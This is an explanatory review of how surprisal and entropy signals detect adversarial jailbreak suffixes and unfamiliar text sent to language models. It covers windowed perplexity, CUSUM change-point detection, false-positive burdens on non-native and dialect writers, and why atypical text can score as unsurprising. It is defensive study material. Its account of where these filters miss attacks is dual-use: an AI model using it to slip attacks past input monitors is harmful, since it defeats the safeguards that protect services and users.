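This estimate of the probability that a token is odd assumes that suffix tokens are picked at random with equal probability, which isn't true of real suffixes. It also changes with λ and μ. An operator would have to check on labelled examples whether tokens given an 80% probability of being odd are odd about 80% of the time.

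Hu and colleagues tested their method on requests with 107 GCG suffixes and on requests without suffixes. The smallest version of GPT-2 separated the two groups perfectly. Larger versions of GPT-2 and four versions of Llama 2 did not do significantly better, so a service could run the detector on an ordinary processor. The first token often caused a false alarm because nothing came before it, so they excluded it.

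The perfect score comes from an easy test, similar to the one where Jain and colleagues' windows detected every GCG prompt. The suffixes were gibberish, and the normal texts were plain requests, without program code or lists of names that might contain several surprising tokens in a row.

Finding the exact tokens of the suffix was harder, and the results were good but not perfect. One measure was intersection over union, the number of tokens in both the marked and the true passage divided by the number in either. If the true suffix is tokens 4 to 6 and the method marks tokens 3 to 6, the value is 3/4, or 0.75. When Hu and colleagues compared scoring models, they chose λ and μ for each model from 861 combinations to maximise this measure. If they used the same prompts for the choice and the test, the results of that comparison are somewhat optimistic.

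### Adding up small shifts

A readable suffix can differ slightly from the request over many tokens without containing any ten-token stretch that is extremely surprising. Alshaalan and Rodrigues look for such a lasting shift with change-point detection, a statistical method that finds where a series of values begins to behave differently. They apply it to the entropy at each token of the user's message, but it also works for surprisal.

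The system prompt provides the baseline, because it stays the same for every request to a service. The detector standardises each entropy value:

Zₜ = (Hₜ − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median is the middle value of the entropies in the system prompt. The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median of their distances from that value. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the entropies follow a bell curve.

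Suppose a very short system prompt has entropies of 1.0, 2.0, 2.4, 3.0 and 6.0 bits. The median is 2.4, the distances from it are 1.4, 0.4, 0, 0.6 and 3.6, and the MAD is 0.6. The divisor is therefore 0.89, and an entropy of 4.2 bits in the user's message becomes (4.2 − 2.4) / 0.89, or about 2. If the largest value were 12 bits instead of 6, neither the median nor the MAD would change, so one extreme position can't distort the baseline.

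The detector then adds up the standardised values with CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a procedure that E. S. Page published in 1954:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − k)

The sum starts at 0 and never falls below it. The constant k, called the slack, is 0 in the main tests. The detector raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h. To estimate where the odd passage began, it goes back to the last token at which the sum was 0 and takes the next one. With a threshold of 4, five tokens might give:

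| Token | Standardised entropy | Running sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | last reset |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | estimated start |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.5 | |
| 5 | 1.0 | 4.5 | alarm |

If tokens 4 and 5 had values of −1 instead, the sum would return to 0 and the single high value at token 3 would have no lasting effect. CUSUM therefore usually needs several high values close together to cross its threshold, whereas one high enough spike can push a window over its threshold.

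The estimated start can be too early. If token 2 had a value of 0 instead of −0.5, the sum would stay at 0.2 and the detector would place the start at token 1. Hu and colleagues' labels mark both the start and the end of the odd passage, but CUSUM doesn't mark the end, because the sum can stay high for some time after the text returns to normal.

A positive slack makes resets more frequent. With k = 0.5, the sum in the example would reach only 3.0 and would not trigger an alarm. With k = 0, the result depends heavily on whether the system prompt is a good baseline for normal messages. Alshaalan and Rodrigues show example curves for Llama 2 7B with a threshold of 43.9. A normal message whose standardised entropy averages only 0.2 would reach that threshold after about 220 tokens. A service that receives long messages would need to check its own traffic for this slow drift.

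### Results on readable suffixes

Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared their detector with windowed perplexity on the 2,024 prompts for each model. They chose the thresholds on four-fifths of the prompts and tested on the remaining fifth, repeating this five times so that each fifth was the test set once. Their main measure was F1, which weights precision and recall equally. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 on this set, because half of the prompts are attacks.

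| Scoring model | F1, best window | F1, change-point detector | AUROC, best window | AUROC, change-point detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The "best window" is the window length with the highest F1 on a given model. On Llama 2 7B, the change-point detector had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the best window and 0.46 for whole-text perplexity. The gain was much smaller on some other models, and on Vicuna 7B windows had a higher AUROC than the detector. Setting the slack k to 0.5 also lowered the detector's F1 on Vicuna 7B to 0.71, below the best window's 0.77.

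The detector also showed where the suffix was. Of the prompts that triggered an alarm on Llama 2 7B, 79.6% were attacks in which the alarm came inside the suffix, and 20.4% were normal prompts. No alarm came before a suffix. For windows, the share inside the suffix was 17% to 46%.

This comparison makes windows look worse than they are. If a ten-token window includes the last few tokens of the request and the first few of the suffix, its alarm doesn't count as inside the suffix, although it points to the right place. Most of the ten-token window's alarms on attack prompts were of this kind. The figures also give the alarm's position, which is later than the estimated start, so they don't measure how accurately the detector finds the suffix's first token.

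The 79.6% and the F1 of 0.82 together imply that the detector caught about 84% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the normal prompts. A service couldn't reject that many normal messages. Alshaalan and Rodrigues instead suggest using the detector to choose which messages to send to Llama Guard, which takes about half a second per prompt.

They tried this on a separate stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks. The detector avoided 42.2% of the calls to the first version of Llama Guard without lowering F1, while the best window avoided 18.2%. With the second version of Llama Guard, the detector avoided 33.8% of calls and the best window 13.5%. These figures use thresholds chosen on the same stream to avoid the most calls while keeping the best F1 to two decimal places, so a service that set its threshold in advance would probably avoid somewhat fewer.

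The normal prompts in that stream had deliberately high perplexities, which makes attacks harder to detect with windows. In a related test on the six models, Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the target perplexities of the normal prompts to three times those of the readable attacks. The best windows' average AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.80, while the change-point detector's rose from 0.87 to 0.88. They chose new thresholds for each condition, so the test doesn't show what happens when a service's traffic changes and its threshold stays the same.

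The detector lost its advantage over windows on unfamiliar attacks. When the threshold was chosen without examples of the attack method used for testing, the best windows had an F1 0.01 to 0.02 higher than the detector's. This comparison favours windows a little, because it uses the best window length for each case. Even so, much of the detector's gain in the main test may depend on having examples of the same attacks when choosing the threshold.

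### Surprisal or entropy

An additional test on Llama 2 7B separated the effect of adding values up from the choice of entropy as the signal:

| Method | Signal | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Surprisal | 0.874 | 0.918 |
| CUSUM | Entropy | 0.818 | 0.878 |
| Highest single token | Surprisal | 0.734 | 0.783 |
| Highest single token | Entropy | 0.699 | 0.706 |

CUSUM raised F1 by 0.12 for entropy and 0.14 for surprisal. Surprisal did better than entropy with both methods, but by a smaller margin. Alshaalan and Rodrigues still use entropy in the rest of their work because it lets them take the baseline from the system prompt. They think surprisal doesn't, although the same forward pass also gives surprisal values for the system prompt's tokens. The comparison covers only one model, but it is a good reason to try accumulated surprisal first.

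Alshaalan and Rodrigues's detector works only if entropy rises in the suffix and stays high. This conflicts with the example chart in *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, where entropy stayed low in the suffix. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's averaged curves for Llama 2 7B show the running sum rising abruptly after a GCG suffix begins and more gradually for readable suffixes.

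Fraser's box plots show similar entropies for requests and suffixes, which removes part of the conflict, but an unchanged entropy wouldn't trigger the change-point detector. Differences between the attacks can't fully explain the remaining disagreement, because both studies include GCG suffixes. Fraser's plots are also unlikely to hide a small shift that CUSUM adds up. If the sum is 0 when a 20-token suffix begins, the suffix needs an average standardised entropy of 2.2 to reach the threshold of 43.9, and a shift of that size should be visible in a box plot.

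The scoring models are a more likely cause. Fraser used GPT-2, a small base model, and scored the attack prompts without a system prompt. Its entropy on the requests was already about 60% of the maximum, or 9.4 bits, which left less room for a rise. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used larger chat models and put a system prompt before every message. Chat tuning and a system prompt can both make a model more certain about ordinary requests, so gibberish might raise its entropy more. Neither study tests this explanation. Scoring the same prompts with both kinds of model, with and without a system prompt, would test it.

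Whether entropy rises in a suffix affects the choice of baseline. Fraser's S₂ subtracts entropy from surprisal, which leaves the jump in surprisal intact if entropy stays level but removes part of it if entropy rises. Surprisal alone keeps the whole jump. It was higher in the suffixes in Fraser's plots and was the stronger signal in the Llama 2 7B test.

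## Why ordinary text can score as highly surprising

An ordinary message can score higher than an attack. In Alon and Kamfonas's data, some normal prompts had ten times the perplexity of the machine-generated attacks. High surprisal means only that the scoring model gave the tokens low probabilities. That can happen because they could not have been predicted from the text, because the model's training covered that kind of text poorly, or because the model had too little context.

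### Names, numbers and web addresses

Some tokens carry information that the preceding text doesn't contain. Suppose a message says "My order number is" and continues with six random digits. If a model assigns equal probability to all million possible numbers, each has a surprisal of 19.9 bits. No model, however large, can achieve a lower average. If the tokeniser splits the number into two groups of three digits, each group has a surprisal of about 10 bits, which is the per-token average at which a perplexity threshold of 1,000 flags a text.

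A model can easily predict most of the "https://www." that opens a web address, but an identifier of eleven random characters from a set of 64 adds 66 bits of surprisal, or 11 bits per token if it spans six tokens. A ten-token window containing the identifier and four ordinary tokens of 4 bits each would average 8.2 bits per token. If the same address appears again later in the text, its tokens have almost no surprisal, because the model can predict them from the first occurrence.

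Names work the same way, although some are much more common than others. Subtracting the entropy helps if the model predicts that a name or number is coming, but not if an address appears unexpectedly.

### Code, mathematics and other languages

Alon and Kamfonas inspected their normal prompts and found high perplexity mainly in single words and short phrases from conversations, especially those with non-English tokens, mathematical expressions, program code, misspelt English or irregular symbols. They don't give a separate false positive rate for each cause.

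Program code mixes very predictable tokens with arbitrary ones. A closing bracket may have almost no surprisal, while a new variable name such as `rain_total_mm` may have a lot. Later uses of the name are easier to predict. A long program can therefore have normal perplexity but still contain short windows that exceed a surprisal threshold. A scoring model trained on a lot of code will predict brackets and keywords well, but it can't reliably predict which names a programmer will choose.

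Text in a language that was rare in the training data has high surprisal throughout. Surprisal also jumps at the first word after a switch between languages, even if the model predicts both languages well. It then falls as the model gets more context in the new language.

The tokens that make up a misspelt word rarely occur together, so they tend to have high surprisal. For example, "tomorrow" might be a single token with 2 bits of surprisal, while "tommorow" might become three tokens with 11, 6 and 3 bits, or 20 in total. These tokens are next to each other, so a short window covers all of them.

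Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, measured how much average surprisal differs between kinds of Czech text. They used the base version of Llama 3.2 1B because GPT-2 predicts Czech poorly. They scored up to 512 tokens of each text and left out the first 50, where the model has little context. (They call the result entropy, and the values appear to be in nats.)

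| Human-written Czech text | Average surprisal per token | Standard deviation | Share above 3.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis abstracts, 2020–2021 | 2.34 | 0.36 | 2% |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.40 | 0.30 | 1% |
| Online news | 2.82 | 0.36 | 22% |
| Essays by native-speaking pupils | 3.19 | 0.49 | 57% |
| Czech National Corpus, mostly newspapers and magazines | 3.30 | 0.27 | 77% |
| Essays by non-native speakers | 3.48 | 0.57 | 75% |

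The last column shows the estimated share of other texts that a filter would flag if an operator set its threshold to flag 1% of Wikipedia articles. The estimate is based on the means and standard deviations and assumes a bell curve, which the data roughly followed. The filter would flag about three-quarters of the texts from the national corpus, although professional writers and editors produced most of them. Al Ali and colleagues think that Wikipedia and online news score lower because Llama's training data included such text.

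### The beginning of a text

*Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (Verma, Tomlin and Klein, 2023) measured surprisal with GPT-2 models and averaged it at each word position over thousands of news articles, from two English collections and one Arabic one. In all three, average surprisal fell sharply at the beginning of the articles.

After that, the curve for one English collection kept falling slowly, the other English curve rose before levelling off, and the Arabic curve rose slowly and then fell. A correction for position that suits one kind of text may therefore not suit another.

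Verma and colleagues supplied some of the missing context in two experiments. Giving the model an article's title made the surprisal of the first words much lower, but made little difference after 100 words. Fine-tuning the model on similar articles also lowered surprisal most at the beginning. They suggest that a model without this fine-tuning first has to infer the kind of text from the text itself.

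Predictions continue to improve over long contexts. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) compares predictions after 16 tokens of context with predictions after about 100 kilobytes. With the longer context, the average entropy was lower by 1.3 to 1.4 bits per token in books and 1.4 to 1.5 bits in scientific documents. Average surprisal also fell and stayed between zero and 4% above the entropy at every context length, an excess of at most 0.16 bits if the entropy is 4 bits. This is good evidence that subtracting the entropy removes most of the position effect for such texts, at least after the first 16 tokens.

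A detector can also avoid the problem by scoring only tokens that have enough context. *A Content-Based Novelty Measure for Scholarly Publications* (2024) requires at least 256 or 512 preceding tokens. This works for academic papers, but a chatbot filter with the same rule would leave most messages unscored and miss any odd passage near the start of a longer one. In a conversation, earlier turns can provide the context instead. For example, "Yes" is easier to predict after a yes-or-no question than on its own.

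*CIG* (2026), a study of how much information each turn adds to a discussion, corrects for length by dividing an utterance's average surprisal by the mean for utterances with the same number of tokens. If three-token messages normally average 9 bits per token and 300-token messages average 4, a short message and a long one that both average 11 bits would score 1.2 and 2.75, so only the long one would stand out. The correction requires enough normal messages of every length to give a stable mean.

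### Which writers bear the errors

Most evidence on unequal errors comes from detectors of machine-written text, for which low surprisal is a sign that a machine wrote the text. In the best-known study, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. For comparison, they used 88 essays by American eighth-grade pupils.

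On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had significantly lower perplexity than the others. Liang and colleagues attribute the lower perplexity to a narrower range of words and sentence structures.

To test this explanation, they asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The false positive rate fell to 12%, even though ChatGPT had now written part of the text. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays raised their rate to 57%. These results support the explanation, but the samples were small, most of the detectors used GPT-2, and the two groups differed in more than their native language.

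A filter for high surprisal would err in the opposite direction. Al Ali and colleagues scored the same essays with Llama and found averages of 2.50 for the TOEFL essays and 2.99 for the American ones. A threshold that flagged 1% of the American essays as too surprising would flag almost none of the TOEFL essays. Groups of writers can still differ in average surprisal, so a single threshold can give them very different error rates.

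The difference was reversed in the Czech essays, where non-native speakers averaged 3.48 and native-speaking pupils 3.19, with 450 essays in each group. By the same bell-curve estimate, a threshold that flagged 1% of the native speakers' essays would flag about 7% of the non-native speakers' essays.

Al Ali and colleagues explain that a limited vocabulary lowers surprisal while grammatical errors raise it. Errors probably have the larger effect in Czech because its words have many more inflected forms than English words. Essays by more advanced non-native writers had lower surprisal and didn't differ significantly from those by native speakers aged 16 to 18, although each of those groups had only 29 essays. The researchers matched the larger groups by length but not by topic, so topic could explain part of the difference.

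Later work disagrees about how large and widespread the original bias is. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) concluded that there was not yet enough evidence of it. The paper noted that Turnitin had reported no such bias in its own detector, which Liang and colleagues hadn't tested, on larger collections of longer texts. However, according to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), Stowe and colleagues (2026) found that sixteen systems labelled learners' English essays as machine-written more often.

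Al Ali and colleagues also ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the original essays. It flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. This gap was smaller than the average gap in 2023 but still large. Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with surprisal, so something else must have caused most of these errors. Plagramme flagged 2% of Czech essays by non-native speakers and 1% of those by native-speaking pupils, which is not a significant difference.

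Comparisons between groups can't easily separate the writers' language from their topics and circumstances. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, therefore compared two versions of the same document. They had 135,389 academic texts by non-native writers, before and after a native speaker edited them. For texts from before ChatGPT, five of the 13 detectors had these false positive rates:

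| Detector | Signal | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Average surprisal | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Entropy | Average entropy | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Excess surprisal | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | Comparison of two models | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | Learned from labelled examples | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The rates near 100% probably reflect the default thresholds more than the writers, because academic prose can be very predictable and the study included no manuscripts by native speakers. The changes after editing are more informative. Editing raised the Fast-DetectGPT score, which means it lowered the excess surprisal. A filter for high surprisal might therefore flag the unedited versions slightly more often, as the Czech results would suggest. One of the study's three authors works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents.

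*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* adds that a difference between groups may come partly from the conditions in which they usually write. For example, an exam essay has to follow a fixed format, which could make anyone's writing more predictable.

A filter for high surprisal would probably wrongly flag more text by people who misspell words, mix languages or write in a dialect that is rare in the scoring model's training data. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for bias in detectors of machine-written text, includes African American Vernacular English, Singaporean English and informal youth slang. An operator could use the same texts to check a surprisal filter.

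### How many alarms are correct

Suppose a detector catches 90% of abnormal inputs and flags 7% of normal ones, close to the rates Jain and colleagues measured on AlpacaEval. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are abnormal, the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 693 of the 9,900 normal inputs, so only 90 of its 783 alarms, or about 11%, are correct.

In general, this share is

correct alarms = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

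where p is the share of inputs that are abnormal, r is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate. With r at 90%, the formula gives:

| Abnormal inputs | f = 7% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 59% | 91% | 99% |

Lowering the false positive rate raises the share of correct alarms much more than catching more abnormal inputs does. If the detector in the example caught all 100 abnormal inputs, that share would rise only from 11% to 13%.

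Alshaalan and Rodrigues cite a rate of 3% to 10% for toxic and unsafe inputs in large logs of real use. Most of these inputs are probably plainly worded and have ordinary surprisal. Inputs with a machine-generated suffix are likely much rarer, so the upper rows of the table are more realistic for a filter aimed at suffixes.

The same problem occurs within a single text. A rule that flags 1% of normal tokens will flag about ten tokens in a normal 1,000-token text. That may be acceptable for a person looking for unusual words. But if one flagged token is enough to reject a text, the rule can flag only about one normal token in 100,000 if it is to accept 99% of normal 1,000-token texts, assuming that flags are independent.

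### Setting thresholds and checking alarms

Separate thresholds for each language or text type would correct much of the imbalance in the Czech data. By the same estimate, a threshold that flags 1% of texts would be 3.10 for Wikipedia articles and 3.93 for the national corpus. However, the higher threshold would make the filter less sensitive to odd texts in the national corpus. An odd text with an average surprisal of 3.5 would be flagged among the Wikipedia articles but missed in the national corpus.

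The program also has to identify the type of text before it can choose the threshold, which is difficult for a short message or one that mixes prose and code. Each type needs its own sample of normal text. If an operator sets the threshold so that it flags ten of 1,000 sample messages, the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. Samples of that size for each combination of ten languages and five text types would require 50,000 messages.

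Real traffic is the best source for these samples, because public datasets may contain few of the names, code fragments and one-word replies that users send. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind set its filter's threshold using harmless emails, the kind of text the filter would score. At a false positive rate of 1%, the filter caught 69% of gibberish attacks against Gemini 1.5 Pro and 75% against Gemini 1.5 Flash. But the harmless emails were spam, so the false positive rate for ordinary correspondence could differ.

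Samples of real traffic can also contain attacks. If 1% of a sample is abnormal and scores higher than everything else, a threshold that flags the top 0.5% misses half the abnormal inputs. Traffic changes over time too, for example when a service opens in a new country. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend recalibrating periodically and checking false positives separately for each language and subject area.

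Even a well-calibrated filter will make errors, and their harm depends on what happens after an alarm. The service can send a flagged request to a slower, more accurate check instead of refusing it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the first version of Llama Guard on a stream of mostly normal prompts. It caught 85% of the attacks, and 77% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 1.1%.

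If Llama Guard performed equally well on the 783 alarms in the example, it would confirm about 77 of the 90 attacks and wrongly reject about 8 of the 693 normal inputs. About 90% of the rejections would be correct, compared with 11% without the second check. The service would run Llama Guard on only 8% of its inputs.

The combination catches fewer attacks than either detector alone because an attack has to trigger both. In the example, the share caught falls from 90% to 77%. The calculation also assumes that the two detectors make errors independently, which may not be true for unusual text. The savings can be much smaller in practice. In Alshaalan and Rodrigues's test, the first stage still sent 78% of the prompts to the first version of Llama Guard at the threshold with the highest F1. A normal user whose message triggers the first detector usually waits only about half a second longer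 for an answer.

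## Why unfamiliar text can score as unsurprising

A filter that rejects high-surprisal text can also let through text from an unfamiliar source when that text is easy to predict. Some of the clearest evidence comes from image models, which assign likelihoods to colour values much as language models assign them to tokens.

### Image models that give the wrong pictures a higher likelihood

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored photographs of house numbers from another set, SVHN, which the model had never processed. They repeated the test with greyscale pictures, training on clothing (FashionMNIST) and scoring handwritten digits (MNIST). Their measure, bits per dimension, is the image counterpart of average surprisal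 per token, with one value for each colour value in the picture:

| Training images | New images from the same source | Images from the other source |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |

In both tests the unfamiliar images scored more than one bit lower per colour value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of scores for the house numbers had shifted, so the difference wasn't due to a few outliers. A detector that flagged high surprisal would therefore have flagged the familiar photographs first. Training five models separately and averaging their likelihoods barely changed the result.

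When Nalisnick and colleagues swapped the datasets and trained Glow on house numbers, it did not assign a higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. They concluded that the house numbers "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 data. The two sets have similar average colour values, but the values vary less in the house numbers.

Suppose a model of a single number uses a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The surprisal of a value x, in nats, is then a constant plus x²/2. Values drawn from that curve average 0.5 nats above the constant. Values from a narrower curve with the same mean and a variance of 0.25 average only 0.125 nats above it. These values are less surprising, even though they come from a different source, because they stay closer to the centre, where the model's density is highest.

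Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the likelihood gap between the two image sets under a simplified version of Glow. It predicts a higher likelihood for the house numbers whatever the model's parameters are. They acknowledge that the approximation is crude, but they also tested the explanation directly by making images greyer, which reduces the variation in colour. This raised the likelihood of both sets. An image of one uniform colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The rows of exclamation marks in Alon and Kamfonas's data are a textual counterpart. Prompts ending in them had a perplexity below 18.

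The same problem occurred with PixelCNN, an image model that works more like a language model. It predicts one colour value at a time from the values before it, and the version in this study used a fixed set of possible values. The problem therefore isn't limited to Glow or to models of continuous quantities.

### How a different source can have lower surprisal

The general reason follows from the definitions of surprisal and entropy. Suppose that the next token comes from a source with probabilities q, while the scoring model assigns probabilities p. The average surprisal is

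−Σ q(x) log₂ p(x) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

where H(q) is the entropy of the source and KL(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ (q(x) / p(x))

The divergence is 0 if q and p are identical and positive otherwise. Subtracting the entropy that the model computes at that position, H(p), gives the average excess surprisal:

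average excess = KL(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p)

A different source raises the first term, but it can lower H(q) by a larger amount, which makes the average excess negative. For a longer text, the equation holds at each position, given the tokens before it.

The three-token example "She put the kettle on the" shows how this works. The model gives "stove" a probability of 0.7, "table" 0.2 and "shelf" 0.1, so H(p) is 1.16 bits. Five sources would have these averages, in bits:

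| Source of the next token | KL(q‖p) | H(q) | Average surprisal | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0 |
| Always "stove" | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 | −0.64 |
| All three equally often | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.05 | 0.90 |
| Always "shelf" | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 | 2.17 |
| "Stove" 77%, "shelf" 23% | 0.38 | 0.78 | 1.16 | 0.00 |

The source that always produces "stove" has a slightly higher KL divergence from the model than the source that uses all three tokens equally often. But its average surprisal is below normal, while the evenly mixed source's is well above it. The last source never produces "table", yet its average surprisal equals that of tokens drawn from the model itself.

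Nalisnick and colleagues use the same relation to explain why training works. During training the source is fixed, so H(q) is constant and lowering the average surprisal must lower the divergence. A detector compares texts from different sources, so H(q) varies and low surprisal no longer implies a small divergence.

### Typical texts and the most probable text

Suppose a program independently draws 100 endings for the kettle sentence from the model's probabilities. The most probable single sequence is "stove" 100 times, with a total surprisal of 51 bits, but its probability is about 3 in 10 quadrillion. Nearly all sequences drawn this way have a total surprisal close to 116 bits, or 100 times the entropy, with a standard deviation of about 10 bits. Each of these sequences is less probable than the all-"stove" sequence, but there are vastly more of them.

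Information theorists call such sequences typical. A sequence of N independent values belongs to the typical set if its average surprisal is within a chosen distance ε of the entropy:

| average surprisal − H(p) | ≤ ε

Nalisnick and other researchers later used this idea to propose a detector that flags inputs whose average surprisal is either unusually low or unusually high. For a text, the natural equivalent is to flag an average excess too far from 0 in either direction.

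This would catch the source that always produces "stove", along with the uniformly coloured images. It would miss the source with 77% "stove" and 23% "shelf", because its average surprisal is normal. A program could find this source by counting how often each token occurs, but it would need many examples from the same position, and a filter that scores one message at a time has only one.

A lower limit on surprisal also causes new false alarms, because a standard licence agreement, a nursery rhyme or a quoted email can be much easier to predict than normal messages. An operator who is willing to wrongly flag 1% of normal texts has to divide that 1% between the two ends of the range, which makes the filter less sensitive to high surprisal.

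### Why even a perfect model can fail

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that these errors would persist even if the model's probabilities were exactly right. Their proofs concern continuous data, for which a model computes a probability density instead of a probability. The density at a point depends on the units or coordinates that describe the data.

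Suppose a machine cuts squares whose sides are equally likely to be any length from 0 to 1 metre. If a model describes each square by its side length, all squares have the same probability density. If it describes them by area, a square with 0.1-metre sides has a density of 5 per square metre, and one with 0.9-metre sides has a density of only 0.56. The larger square now looks nine times less likely than the smaller one, although the machine and the squares haven't changed.

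Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with a perfect model, whether an object is an anomaly shouldn't depend on such a choice of description. They then prove that density-based detectors violate this principle very badly:

- Under mild conditions, a reversible change of coordinates can give every point the same density. Neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can then separate normal points from anomalies.
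- Another change can give each point almost any density one likes, including a complete reversal of the original ranking.
- With two or more dimensions, a third can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was.

Default coordinates can mislead a detector too, not only ones chosen to do so. In one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, an image contains a few white pixels, which most people would call anomalies, among thousands of nearly black ones. The two groups have the same density because the black pixels are spread over a volume of colour values 1,000 times larger. Both kinds of detector pick out a particular shade of dark grey instead of the white pixels.

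A concurrent study that Le Lan and Dinh discuss attributes the failures to errors in the models instead. It assumes that normal and abnormal data never overlap, so a perfect model would give every anomaly a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either set of images would make the two overlap. Better models would solve the problem if the study is right, but not if Le Lan and Dinh are. For text, the no-overlap assumption would be hard to defend, since a normal user could write almost any fluent message.

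### What carries over to text

A language model assigns a probability to each string rather than a density to each point in a continuous space, so renumbering the vocabulary doesn't change any string's probability. Le Lan and Dinh therefore say that their proofs don't apply directly to discrete data.

They argue that a similar problem remains, because someone still has to decide which inputs count as the same. The probabilities depend on tokenisation, on whether words are reduced to their dictionary forms, and even on the choice of language. Katz's example, in which "Paris" and "PARIS" split probability between them, is a small case of this.

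Suppose that half of the messages to a weather service ask whether it will rain, in 64 equally common wordings, and another 2% are copies of a single advertisement. A perfect model of this traffic gives each wording of the rain question a probability of 1 in 128, which is a surprisal of 7 bits. The advertisement has a surprisal of 5.6 bits, although questions about rain are 25 times as common. Grouping messages by meaning first would reduce the rain question to 1 bit and leave the advertisement at 5.6, but someone would have to judge which messages mean the same thing.

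The equation for average excess and the idea of typicality already apply to discrete probabilities, so they need no adjustment. Le Lan and Dinh recommend comparing two models, as in the earlier likelihood ratios, because a change of coordinates scales both densities by the same factor.

### Tests on unfamiliar kinds of text

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) measured how well perplexity distinguishes unfamiliar text from the Pile, using Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on the Pile, to score the text. Perplexity recognised tweets almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. It also did fairly well on articles about long Covid (0.90) and clinical records (0.86), but much worse on posts from the forum 4chan (0.65). On public companies' annual reports, its AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

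Tweets contain abbreviations, usernames and hashtags, so their style affects a large share of the tokens. Annual reports are mostly complete sentences and repeat many standard legal and accounting phrases. This repetition lowers H(q), which could offset any surprisal the divergence adds. Hofmann and colleagues did not test this explanation. The Pile may also contain enough similar business prose to make the reports largely familiar to the model.

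A new style generally changes the average surprisal more easily than a new subject does. If an unfamiliar style adds 2 bits to every token in a 20-token message, the average rises by 2 bits. If an unfamiliar subject adds 8 bits to each of two nouns and nothing to the other tokens, the average rises by only 0.8 bits. The soup recipe sent to an airline is an extreme case because the new subject adds nothing.

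Hofmann and colleagues also tested output perplexity as a signal in models that summarise or translate. The detector computes it from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its own summary or translation. If an unfamiliar input makes the model less certain about its answer, the output should have higher perplexity.

For summaries, they used PEGASUS, which had been fine-tuned on BBC news articles. For translation from English to French, they trained a model on the WMT15 collection. These are the AUROCs for perplexity and for the entropy of the output, leaving out three further sets of news text from the translation test:

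| Task | Unfamiliar input | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Articles from CNN and the Daily Mail | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Summary | Articles from 38 news publications | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Summary | Reddit posts | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Summary | Casual dialogues | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Translation | Information technology | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Translation | Subtitles | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Translation | Medical texts | 0.73 | 0.51 |
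| Translation | The Koran | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Translation | Legal texts | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Perplexity was worse than guessing for the CNN and Daily Mail articles. Hofmann and colleagues describe a finding by Ren and colleagues (2023) that may partly explain this. A model trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. A model that has learned such a stock sentence can write it with high confidence, so the output has low perplexity even though the model has failed at its task.

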